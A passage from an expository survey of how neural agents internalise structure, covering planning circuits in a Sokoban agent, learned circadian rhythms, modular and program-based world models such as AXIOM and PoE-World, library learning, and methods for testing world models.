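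The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from tick to tick. Some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target until they met a box or a forward route, and several could grow in the same tick. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that saves computation by working from both ends of a problem.

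The routes also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the central target, but the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the squares it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced this one. In another level, the plan at first sent two boxes to the same target. One of them could reach no other target, and the other box's route then switched to a free one.

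Bush and colleagues also tried boards unlike any in training. The network formed routes on boards with five or six boxes, and even on boards without the agent. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When a wall disappeared and opened a better route, the plan changed in only some levels. These examples come from levels built to make plans easy to see, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

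### Changing the plan

If the agent acts on these plans, changing one should change its route. To make the network represent answer *k* at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for that answer, wₖ, to the memory *g* at that square:

g ← g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were the agent's own paths to the boxes in one set of levels and paths for a box in the other. The researchers added "never" along the short route and a direction at the first square of the long one, and left the rest of the long route to the network. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions each.

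For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over five random vectors.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vector | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, probe vector | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
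| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did better than expected, and their results varied greatly. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes push the agent onto the other route. The most convincing result is for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors rarely worked. The result for box routes in the first layer is much weaker.

The effect also shrinks on difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes in 2024 on about 24,000 positions from a standard set of hard levels, intervening only at the square where the agent or box currently stood. The box probe redirected the move in 49.3 per cent of cases and the agent probe in 7.1 per cent. Many failures occurred when the new direction would have left a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figures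 rose to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan. The plan for the boxes therefore clearly guides the agent, but what the network still stores at all the other squares can counteract a change at one square.

### Thinking time

A network that improves its plan step by step should benefit from more steps. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the plans decoded with the probes predicted the agent's later actions more and more accurately.

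In the 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, six such thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 per cent, while more than 16 were slightly counterproductive. The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too soon when it didn't have them.

The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost points for every step. Its plans were worse than usual when it began circling, and they grew by 2.03 squares per step while it circled, compared with 1.37 at similar moments in other episodes. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before it moved eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The researchers also trained agents that lost fewer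 points for waiting than for moving. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more these agents waited instead of circling. Most of the circles appear to help the agent plan, though some may be accidents.

Planning appears early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given time to think. This correlation may not be causal, since almost everything about an agent improves early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues trained for 2 billion steps and found that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million.

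### The planning mechanism in the weights

A probe shows what the network stores but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the weights. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and could read the plan from many of them without a probe. In a channel for "push right", for example, a high value at a square means a box there will go right.

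The researchers classified 59 of the channels as path channels. Of these, 20 represent a box's moves in one direction, 10 represent the agent's moves in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mostly hold the next action or the position of objects, or have no clear meaning. To test this division, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the others lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing only 37 randomly chosen path channels, the same number as in the other group, still lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

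Short-term path channels hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels hold later ones. This separation matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network holds the later push in a long-term channel, then moves it to a short-term one after the first push.

The kernels that connect these channels perform a few small operations.

- Starting kernels respond to boxes and targets on the board and activate path channels next to them.
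- Extension kernels copy a value to the next square along its direction. One kind works forward from boxes and another backward from targets. Turning kernels copy a value into the channel for a different direction. They are weaker, so routes run straight until something stops them.
- Stopping signals put negative values at walls and targets, which keeps a route from running through them.
- Competition kernels let the channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so that one direction wins.

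### A short plan, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues followed these operations on a board with two equally good routes. We can follow them on a simplified board with rows A B C, D E F and G H I. The box is on A and the target is on I. Square E is a wall, and more walls run below the bottom row and to the right of the last column. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

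| Stage | "Push down" active at | "Push right" active at |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, F | A, H |
| Extension | A, D, C, F | A, B, G, H |
| One route left | A, D | G, H |

First, the box on A activates "down" and "right" there, and the target activates the two pushes that could move a box onto I, "down" from F and "right" from H. The forward kernels then extend "down" from A to D and "right" from A to B. The backward kernels extend "down" from F to C and "right" from H to G, which completes both routes. The wall below G stops "down" from extending past D, and the wall beside C stops "right" from extending past B.

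The two directions still compete at A. By the end of training, the connection from a direction to itself had an average strength of about 0.5, and the connection between different directions about −0.2. Suppose "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, and ignore every other input. After one update, "down" is 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.32 and "right" is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.25. "Right" has fallen from 90 per cent of the value of "down" to 78 per cent. It falls to 55 per cent after the second update and 20 per cent after the third, and becomes negative after the fourth. Both values shrink in this example, but in the real network other inputs keep the stronger one from fading.

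In the case that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, the two directions had almost equal starting values, and the network chose "down" because that direction's connection to itself was stronger. Both routes were visible while the network computed its first move, and it settled on one while computing the second. When the researchers removed the kernels between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

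The network still has to turn the box's route into steps for the player. To push the box down from A, the player must stand above A, so the channels for the player's moves copy the box's route one square higher. They also extend a route from the player to the square above A. Another group of channels picks out the move at the player's current position and spreads it over the whole grid, where the final layers use it. As the player and box move, input from the new board removes the steps already taken from the planned routes.

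### Dead ends and the choice between routes

Sometimes a route runs into a dead end. In a 20 × 20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues designed, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. It went straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned at one wall and ended at another. The second wall produced a strong negative value, and the extension kernels carried it back along the route to the junction. Turning then became the stronger option there, and the new route connected with the route growing from the box.

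The researchers then made the values at the dead end positive. The false route remained and continued through the wall. They repeated this test at other places where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The intervention kept the plan from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, possibly because negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes.

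The same kernels therefore extend good routes and erase bad ones, which is a learned form of reuse within one task. They also encode where a push in each direction takes a box, which is part of a world model. This information is visible in the weights, whereas the theorems on competent agents imply only that it could be recovered from the agent's choices.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not do this. They found no representation of a plan's value, and how much thinking time the agent needed did not track the number of positions a standard search algorithm explores. The 2025 analysis makes that conclusion harder to defend, because it shows that the agent represents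 competing routes side by side and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

But the mechanism does not choose by expected reward. In a 2025 test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger signal. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore normally prefers short routes because they connect first, and the strength of a route's signal doesn't measure how many moves it takes.

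Some behaviour is still unexplained. The agent sometimes works on one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to a board can also affect which plan the agent chooses.

### What the game supplied and what the architecture supplied

Training gave the agent no labelled plans and no reward for forming them, and its design includes no search procedure or model of the game. But its architecture suits Sokoban well. The memory has one place for each square of the board, so the network did not have to learn a map. Each kernel reaches only as far as the neighbouring squares, which is also how far a push moves a box. The network runs for repeated ticks, which suits extending a route one square at a time.

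Sharing the kernels also greatly reduces how much the network has to learn. A kernel between two channels has nine weights and works on all 64 squares. A fully connected layer would need 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights to link the same two channels, and the network would have to learn separately for every square that pushing right moves a box to the right. The architecture therefore builds in the reuse of one rule across the board, while training determined which rules the kernels contain and how they combine into a planner.

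The game rewards planning, and a small kernel can express its rules. These kernels would fit the game badly if the effect of a push depended on distant squares or differed from place to place. The solution is stable, at least for this game and architecture. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks with different random starting weights, and competition between directions in most of them. In the network they studied most closely, that competition had formed by 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

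In 2024, the researchers tested the agent on larger boards to see how general its learned procedure is. The agent's last layers accept only boards of the training size, so they replaced those layers with probes that read the next action from the convolutional part. The modified agent solved 221 of 486 levels from another collection that were no larger than the training boards, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both width and height. It solved long zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide and failed at 16, however much time it had to compute.

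The 2025 analysis explains this failure. Routes fade as they grow longer, and training never required long ones. Multiplying the memory-update weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide without retraining. Larger factors could leave the plan stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity elsewhere. The procedure therefore works beyond its training conditions, but the trained weights, which were just strong enough for small boards, limit its range.

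Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with one tick per move, in DRC agents with more than three, and in an agent based on a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrent memory. They found preliminary evidence in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, another grid game. These tests show that neither Sokoban nor this exact design is essential. But they keep the most helpful match between network and environment, because a ResNet still applies shared local kernels to a board and Mini PacMan still suits a memory laid out as a grid. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise warn that a transformer, or a network trained on another game, might learn a quite different algorithm.

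### An internal clock from a periodic world

Agents can also learn a regularity in time. In *Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Labash, Stelzer and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to collect food on a 5 × 5 grid with a 3 × 3 food area and a home in one corner. Each day lasted 40 steps, half of them light and half dark. The agent earned 1 point for each piece of food and lost 2.5 points for each step it spent away from home at night.

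The walk home took at least four steps, so an agent that waited until dark to head back was too late. It could see whether it was day or night but not how much of the day was left. Its network had an LSTM layer with ordinary connections. This layer could keep track of time but had no built-in clock.

The trained agent usually left the food area in time to be home by nightfall, but a simple counter that restarted at every sunrise could have done the same. To find out what the agent had learned, Labash and colleagues used two tests from research on the daily rhythms of animals. The first is whether a rhythm persists without any outside signal. After four normal days, they kept the light constantly on or off for four more. The LSTM's activity continued to rise and fall with a period of about 40 steps, and the agent continued to leave the food area at roughly daily intervals, whereas a counter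 that needed a sunrise to restart it would have stopped.

The second test is whether the rhythm can re-synchronise after a shift in the cycle of day and night. The researchers made the second day or the second night ten steps longer. On the third day, the agent left the food area too early, but it was back in step within the next three days. Its weights were fixed during the test, and it had trained only on regular days, so it had never had to recover from such a shift. The learned rhythm was stable enough that changes in the light brought it back into step.

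The rhythm appeared after about 55 training episodes of four days each. Its period was close to 40 steps from the start, and its strength grew until about episode 100. The result held for most of the variations Labash and colleagues tried, including other recurrent layers, layer sizes and training methods. Once learned, the rhythm always persisted in permanent light, but in permanent night it switched on and off over the course of training.

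This is a strong case of internalised structure by the definition used here, because the network produced the rhythm itself and the agent's behaviour followed it under conditions that never occurred in training. The structure is very simple, a single fixed period. Labash and colleagues could not explain why the network developed a rhythm rather than a counter, which would have earned the same reward.

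### Foraging in a larger world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a much richer environment called ForageWorld. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96 × 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired, and avoid predators. Cows run out for a while in areas where the agent has eaten, so it must leave and come back later. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half.

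The agents were model-free, with a recurrent layer of 512 units. In a new arena, they first explored in widening loops and then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. Networks without recurrent memory did considerably worse, so the agents probably relied on memory as well as what they could see.

The researchers then trained linear decoders on the recurrent layer's activations. The decoders could recover the agent's position relative to its starting point as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. One decoder worked across many arenas, probably because the arenas differed in their contents but not in size or orientation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of memory and implicit planning.

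These agents, however, had an extra loss term that trained them to predict their current position. Without it, the decoders did no better than chance, and performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. Strictly speaking, then, the agents did not discover the position code on their own. They also encoded past and future positions, which the extra term did not directly require, but this information did not appear without the term.

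Decoding a future position is also weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. An agent walking steadily towards a familiar lake has a predictable position 50 steps from now, whether or not it has compared that lake with another. In Sokoban, researchers could watch competing routes form, change the plan and see the agent follow the new one. The decoded positions and behaviour patterns from ForageWorld fit planning, but they also fit a good memory combined with learned habits.

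## World models and agents with modularity built in

The Sokoban agents had an architecture suited to the board, but nobody assigned separate jobs to parts of the network. Other researchers do divide their systems in advance, and some of these systems learn new games from very little experience. Because the division is part of the design, it doesn't count as spontaneous discovery under a strict standard. These systems still help us judge ordinary networks. Comparing them with undivided systems shows how much the division helps, and looking inside them shows whether training gives each part a sensible job.

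### Modules that compete for the input

Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a modular model as a set of modules, a routing function that selects which modules are active for a given input, and an aggregation function that combines their outputs. Soft routing uses every module and gives each one a weight, such as 0.7 or 0.3. Hard routing switches each module on or off, which saves computation, but ordinary gradient descent can't train the switches. A tiny change in the router's parameters usually leaves every switch where it was, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero.

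Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, proposed a recurrent network made of small recurrent modules. They argued that many processes in the world run independently most of the time. Two balls, for example, follow separate paths until they collide. To keep *k* processes fully separate, an ordinary recurrent network would need a fraction (k − 1)/k of its connections to be exactly zero, or 90 per cent for ten processes. Their network is divided into modules from the start, and each step has four stages.

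1. Each module uses its current state to divide its attention between the input and an empty input made of zeros.
2. The modules that give the least attention to the empty input win. The designers fix the number of winners.
3. Each winner updates its state with its own weights, while the other modules keep their states unchanged.
4. The winners read from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones.

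Suppose three modules give 90, 20 and 40 per cent of their attention to the empty input, and only the two that give it the least can update. The second and third then update, while the first keeps its memory for later. Goyal and colleagues report that different modules became active for different patterns in a sequence, and that the network generalised well when they changed some of the patterns. The designers chose the number of modules, the competition and the limits on communication, while training determined what each module did.

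### Whether training gives each module a job

A modular network can do better than an undivided one without its modules having specialised, perhaps because it is easier to train. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, separated these possibilities with artificial tasks whose correct division they knew. In the simplest task, the network received two numbers and a label *c* that selected one of *R* rules. The right answer was

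y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

with different constants for each rule. The modular networks had one module per rule, and their output was a weighted sum, Σₘ pₘyₘ, where yₘ is the answer of module *m* and pₘ is its activation.

Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- one network without modules
- a modular network whose routing could use the numbers as well as the label
- a modular network whose routing could use only the label
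- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The researchers trained about 20,000 models, including recurrent and attention-based versions, on 2 to 32 rules. The networks with assigned modules performed best most often, and their advantage was substantial when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn their own routing from all the inputs generally beat the undivided ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the undivided networks did about as well and sometimes better.

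To find out why, the researchers measured two problems. Collapse means that some modules do little or nothing. For the least active module, they measured it as 1 − R · min p(m), where p(m) is a module's average activation. Poor specialisation means that the rule in force tells us little about which module is active. One measure of it is

1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. Both measures run from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). The table works them out for four modules and four equally common rules.

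| How the modules divide the rules | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

In the networks that learned their own routing, both problems worsened as the number of rules increased. Basing the routing only on the label helped only somewhat, even though the label was sufficient for choosing the correct route.

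The formula for the output suggests one reason a module that starts slightly behind the others can stay idle. The gradient for a module's weights contains the factor pₘ, so a module with an activation of 0.01 receives a correction one hundredth as large as it would at full activation. It learns slowly and its outputs stay poor, so raising its activation would usually increase the loss.

The study is limited because Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings and gave every network an unlimited supply of new examples, whereas modules should help most when examples are scarce. Schug and colleagues' modular learners did find usable parts, but on tasks that combined several modules. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that a suitable environment is enough. The data had a perfectly stable division and the networks had the right number of modules, yet ordinary training often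 failed to match the modules to that division. Mittal and colleagues conclude that training needs further help, such as a penalty for unequal use of the modules.

### A world model that grows by explaining objects

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing agent of the same name that uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent. Its world model consists of four mixture models. A mixture model is a set of components, each of which describes one cluster of data.

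- The first groups the pixels of each frame into objects by colour and position.
- The second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- The third contains simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, which all objects share.
- The fourth predicts an object's next motion and the reward from its state, its type, the nearest other object and the player's action.

The components of each mixture compete to explain each new observation. Let ℓ be the expected log-probability that the best component gives to the observation, and p₀ the probability under an empty component. If

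ℓ ≥ log p₀ + log α

the agent updates that component and leaves the others alone. If not, it creates a new component, up to a fixed maximum. With p₀ = 0.02 and α = 0.1, for example, the threshold is 0.002. An observation to which the best component gives 0.01 updates that component, and one to which it gives 0.0005 starts a new one.

This would leave the agent with a large collection of single events, so every 500 frames it tries merging pairs of components in the fourth mixture. It keeps a merge if the simpler model scores better on its predictions of rewards and motions. For example, the agent may store separate events in which a ball hit the bottom of the screen and the agent lost points. After merging them, it predicts the same loss at places along the bottom where the ball has never landed.

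AXIOM's developers compared it with two neural-network agents: BBF, which is model-free, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model. All three had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten simple games. The table gives average total rewards on six of the games for these agents and for a version of AXIOM that could not merge components.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
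| Gold | 190 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −37 | −45 |

AXIOM's average was higher than both BBF's and DreamerV3's in six of the ten games, level with the better of them in two, and lower than both in Cross and Drive. The paper nevertheless claims equal or higher rewards in every game. AXIOM's results on Cross varied a lot between runs, so its lower average there could be noise, but on Drive it trailed BBF by more than the usual variation. AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

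The developers designed these games around objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, which AXIOM also assumes. The two competitors differ from AXIOM in many ways besides modularity, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The version without merging is more informative because it changes only one part. In Gold and Hunt, which depend on applying a lesson to new places, AXIOM lost about three quarters of its reward without merging. In Cross it did better without merging, which the developers attribute to early merges reducing exploration.

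Transfer depended on which features AXIOM used to identify objects. When the developers changed the objects' shapes halfway through a game, AXIOM still recognised them. When they changed the colours, it created new object types and had to relearn how they behaved, so its performance dropped temporarily. The developers could prevent this by making it identify objects by shape alone. They acknowledge that its basic assumptions are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously". AXIOM learns which motions exist and when they occur, but the assumption that the world consists of objects is built in.

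### A world model made of small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds world models from hundreds of short Python programs. The input is a list of objects with their positions and velocities, produced by an object detector that the researchers adjusted by hand for each game. A language model reads short stretches of a demonstration and writes programs that each describe one regularity, for example that touching a skull kills the player.

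The world model treats every program as a probability distribution over what happens next and multiplies the distributions:

P(next) ∝ Πᵢ Pᵢ(next)^θᵢ

The weight θᵢ determines how much program *i* counts, for example when two programs predict different horizontal velocities for a player who presses the left key while standing against a wall.

| | −2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The left key moves the player left" (θ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
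| "A wall stops the player" (θ = 2) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Combined prediction | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Away from walls, the second program gives every velocity the same probability, so multiplying by it leaves the first program's prediction unchanged. Researchers can therefore add a program without rewriting the rest.

An optimiser fits the programs' weights to make the observed frames as probable as possible, and the system deletes any program whose weight falls below a threshold. After the agent gathers more experience, the language model writes more programs and the optimiser refits all the weights.

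Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the agent on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions that rearranged the same kinds of objects. The altered Pong had three balls and three opponents. The agent received a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each original game and none for the altered ones, followed by at most 3,000 steps of practice. The researchers compared it with WorldCoder, in which a language model writes one program for the whole game, and with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected a key.

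| | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

WorldCoder is the fairest comparison for testing modularity because, like PoE-World, it uses programs and a language model. Its program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and included the limits that platforms and ladders place on the player's movement. On randomly chosen frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the entire next observation correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder.

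The agent was far from mastering either game. It still lost at Pong, and in a separate count of planning attempts in Montezuma's Revenge, it succeeded in five out of nine on the original version and four out of nine on the altered one. A language model may also have learned the rules of such famous games from its training text, which could inflate the advantage over PPO. WorldCoder's language model could have learned them too, so the comparison with WorldCoder is fairly good evidence that separate small rules are easier to learn and extend than one large description. It can't show that a neural network would divide its knowledge this way, because the form of the division was fixed before learning began.

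### Naming the fragments that recur

Library learning stores a recurring sequence of operations under a name. AXIOM merges similar components and PoE-World deletes useless programs, but neither step does this. Each shared part is an entry in the library, so we can measure its reuse by counting the programs that call it, whereas Driscoll and colleagues had to infer reuse in recurrent networks from patterns of activity.

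DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, starts with a set of tasks and a small programming language. It then repeats a cycle.

1. It solves as many tasks as it can by searching for short programs, with a neural network to suggest which operations to try first.
2. It compresses the solutions by rewriting them in equivalent forms and looking for fragments that several of them share.
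3. It names a fragment and adds it to the library if this shortens the solutions by more than the new entry costs. Later programs can use the fragment as a single step.

DreamCoder also retrains its neural network on its solutions and on new programs that it generates from the enlarged library. Tasks that were out of reach in one cycle can become easy in the next. With eight operations, for example, there are 8⁶ = 262,144 possible sequences of six steps. If the right sequence consists of two three-step fragments and both are in the library, DreamCoder has ten entries to choose from and needs only two steps, which leaves 10² = 100 sequences. But if the library also contains 200 fragments that rarely recur, the number of sequences rises to 210² = 44,100. A library therefore speeds up learning only when the tasks share structure and the system stores the right fragments.

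DreamCoder finds its own program fragments, but its designers supply the first operations, and its search for short descriptions explicitly rewards reuse. Momennejad and Raileanu propose adding this kind of pressure to the training of neural networks.

### A test world with recurring subprograms

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that doesn't provide this help. A learner sees pairs of 15 × 15 coloured grids, one before and one after a hidden program makes a change, such as rotating the topmost object and then filling in hollow ones. The learner isn't given labels for the operations or told which pairs share a program.

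The environment has two kinds of stable structure. All the programs use the same set of at most 14 operations, and certain sequences of operations recur. For most program lengths, the generator takes half of its programs whole from a pool of frequent subprograms and assembles the rest from shorter entries in the pool. A learner that stored these sequences could explain longer programs with less search.

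The benchmark has eight levels, with longer programs at higher levels. In each task, the learner sees two to five example pairs from one hidden program and must work out the result of applying that program to a new grid. The learner trains on 250,000 pairs at a level and must then solve at least 80 per cent of 10,000 test tasks to continue. A learner that passes the test before training on a level can skip that training, so the benchmark rewards learning that transfers from earlier levels.

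The researchers compared seven kinds of learner, and none got past the second level. Only NEO, a model that five of the researchers had developed earlier, reached that level, and only when grids contained a single object. With several objects, every trained learner failed the first level. About 80 per cent of the programs at the first level have only one or two steps (before the generator filters out redundant ones), so the learners failed long before they needed a large library.

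Large language models, which the researchers did not train on the pairs, also failed the first level. GPT-OSS 120B solved at most 59 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 51 and 64 per cent. But when the researchers gave a PPO learner the operations, the rules for selecting objects and a way to execute programs, it passed all eight levels of the simplest version, so much of the difficulty there must lie in discovering the operations. Scenes with several objects remained hard even with this help.

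NEO's design is partly modular. It represents a change as a sequence of operations from a learned list, applies each with the same network, and is penalised for longer sequences. The designers chose this program-like form, while training determined what each operation does. Other learners represented the whole change as a single item, either one entry from a list or one continuous vector. On tasks with one object and one operation, NEO fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 8.5 per cent for the one-entry learner and 23.5 per cent for the continuous-vector learner. On two-step tasks, NEO solved 88.2 per cent and the one-entry learner 61.6 per cent.

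This supports building sequences out of shared operations, but NEO often applied them in the wrong place. In scenes with two objects, it made the right change to the wrong object in 25.4 per cent of the one-step tasks that changed a single object. In one task, both "the first object" and "the rightmost object" fitted all the examples, and NEO followed the wrong rule. Giving another learner a separate slot for each object raised its average score by 5.1 points in one version of the benchmark and lowered it by 7.3 in another. As with the modules of Mittal and colleagues, providing the slots did not ensure that the learner used them well.

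The results provide little evidence on whether recurring subprograms help, because the learners mostly failed at single operations and none was a library learner like DreamCoder. Still, stable, recurring structure and 250,000 examples were not enough for these learners to find reliable operations, even in a small, noiseless world.

### Subgoals in a pretrained sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) had more success by training a general network first and adding a modular controller afterwards. Their base models, one of them a transformer, learned to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. In one environment the agent moved on a grid, and in the other it controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained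 no rewards and no labels for the subgoals (the places the agents were heading for).

On the grid, linear probes could read the current subgoal from the base model's activations, and they became more accurate as the model saw more of the agent's behaviour. The researchers then trained a small matrix U for each subgoal, using labels, and inserted it halfway through the network:

e ← e + Ue

Here *e* is the activation vector. With the matrix for "blue" in place, the model produced the whole series of movements that led to blue. Switching matrices in the right order made the base model complete longer routes with new orders of subgoals, without retraining. This is an intervention as well as a probe, so it is good evidence that the base model could carry out the subgoals separately.

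Next, they removed the labels and trained a "metacontroller" to choose the matrices. At each step it proposes a code *z̃* for a matrix, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how far the new code replaces the old one:

z ← βz̃ + (1 − β)z

When β = 0 the current subgoal continues, and when β = 1 a new one starts. During this training the metacontroller had access to the entire sequence, including future steps. Its loss rewarded correct predictions of the next action and penalised codes that carried too much information. β stayed near 0 or 1 even though no term in the loss required it to, and it switched almost exactly when the agents changed subgoals.

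This worked only when the base model stayed frozen. When the researchers trained both parts together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, because the base model's weights could adapt to handle the route without the metacontroller dividing it. Like the results of Mittal and colleagues, this suggests that training all the parts at once can leave a useful division unused.

The researchers then tested whether the subgoals helped agents learn new tasks when the only reward came at the end. Suppose a task has four subgoals, each 20 steps away. An agent that explores by varying single movements has to get 80 movements roughly right, while one that chooses subgoals makes only four decisions. Random variation of the base model's actions succeeded about once in a million attempts, so GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, had almost no successes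 to learn from and failed. Reinforcement learning on the metacontroller's codes achieved a high success rate. An earlier hierarchical method, CompILE, did not succeed within a million episodes, and neither did versions of the metacontroller without the switch or with joint training.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, on tasks they had built from subgoals, and they caution that the setting is controlled. The base model learned to represent subgoals through an ordinary objective, predicting the next action, with predicting the next observation as an additional objective. The metacontroller found the boundaries between subgoals without labels, but the designers gave it a switch and a limit on information, and they chose to freeze the base model. The data also came from agents that were already pursuing subgoals, so the base model could learn the subgoals from behaviour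 instead of inventing them.

During reinforcement learning with GRPO, the base model mostly repeated action sequences from its training data and did not produce new orders of subgoals. It contained reusable parts that worked in new orders, but it needed the added controller to combine them.

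## How to test whether structure is internalised

Kobayashi and colleagues backed up their probe for subgoals with an intervention, which made the evidence much stronger. Any test can pass a network that lacks the structure or fail one that has it, so it helps to know which explanations each test rules out.

### Accuracy on new and altered inputs

The usual first test is accuracy on held-out examples. High accuracy rules out simple memorisation of the training answers, but little else. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives an example of a false positive based on the game Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent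 of positions, even though it encodes nothing about the board.

Held-out accuracy can also stay low after a network has learned an algorithm. In the network that Nanda and colleagues tracked through training, this happened while memorised answers still interfered with the rotation procedure.

A more demanding test is to lengthen a sequence, block a route or otherwise change the inputs in a way that a model should handle if it has internalised the structure. Vafa and colleagues did this with transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" shortest routes, found after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. No pair of starting point and destination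 appeared in both the training and test data.

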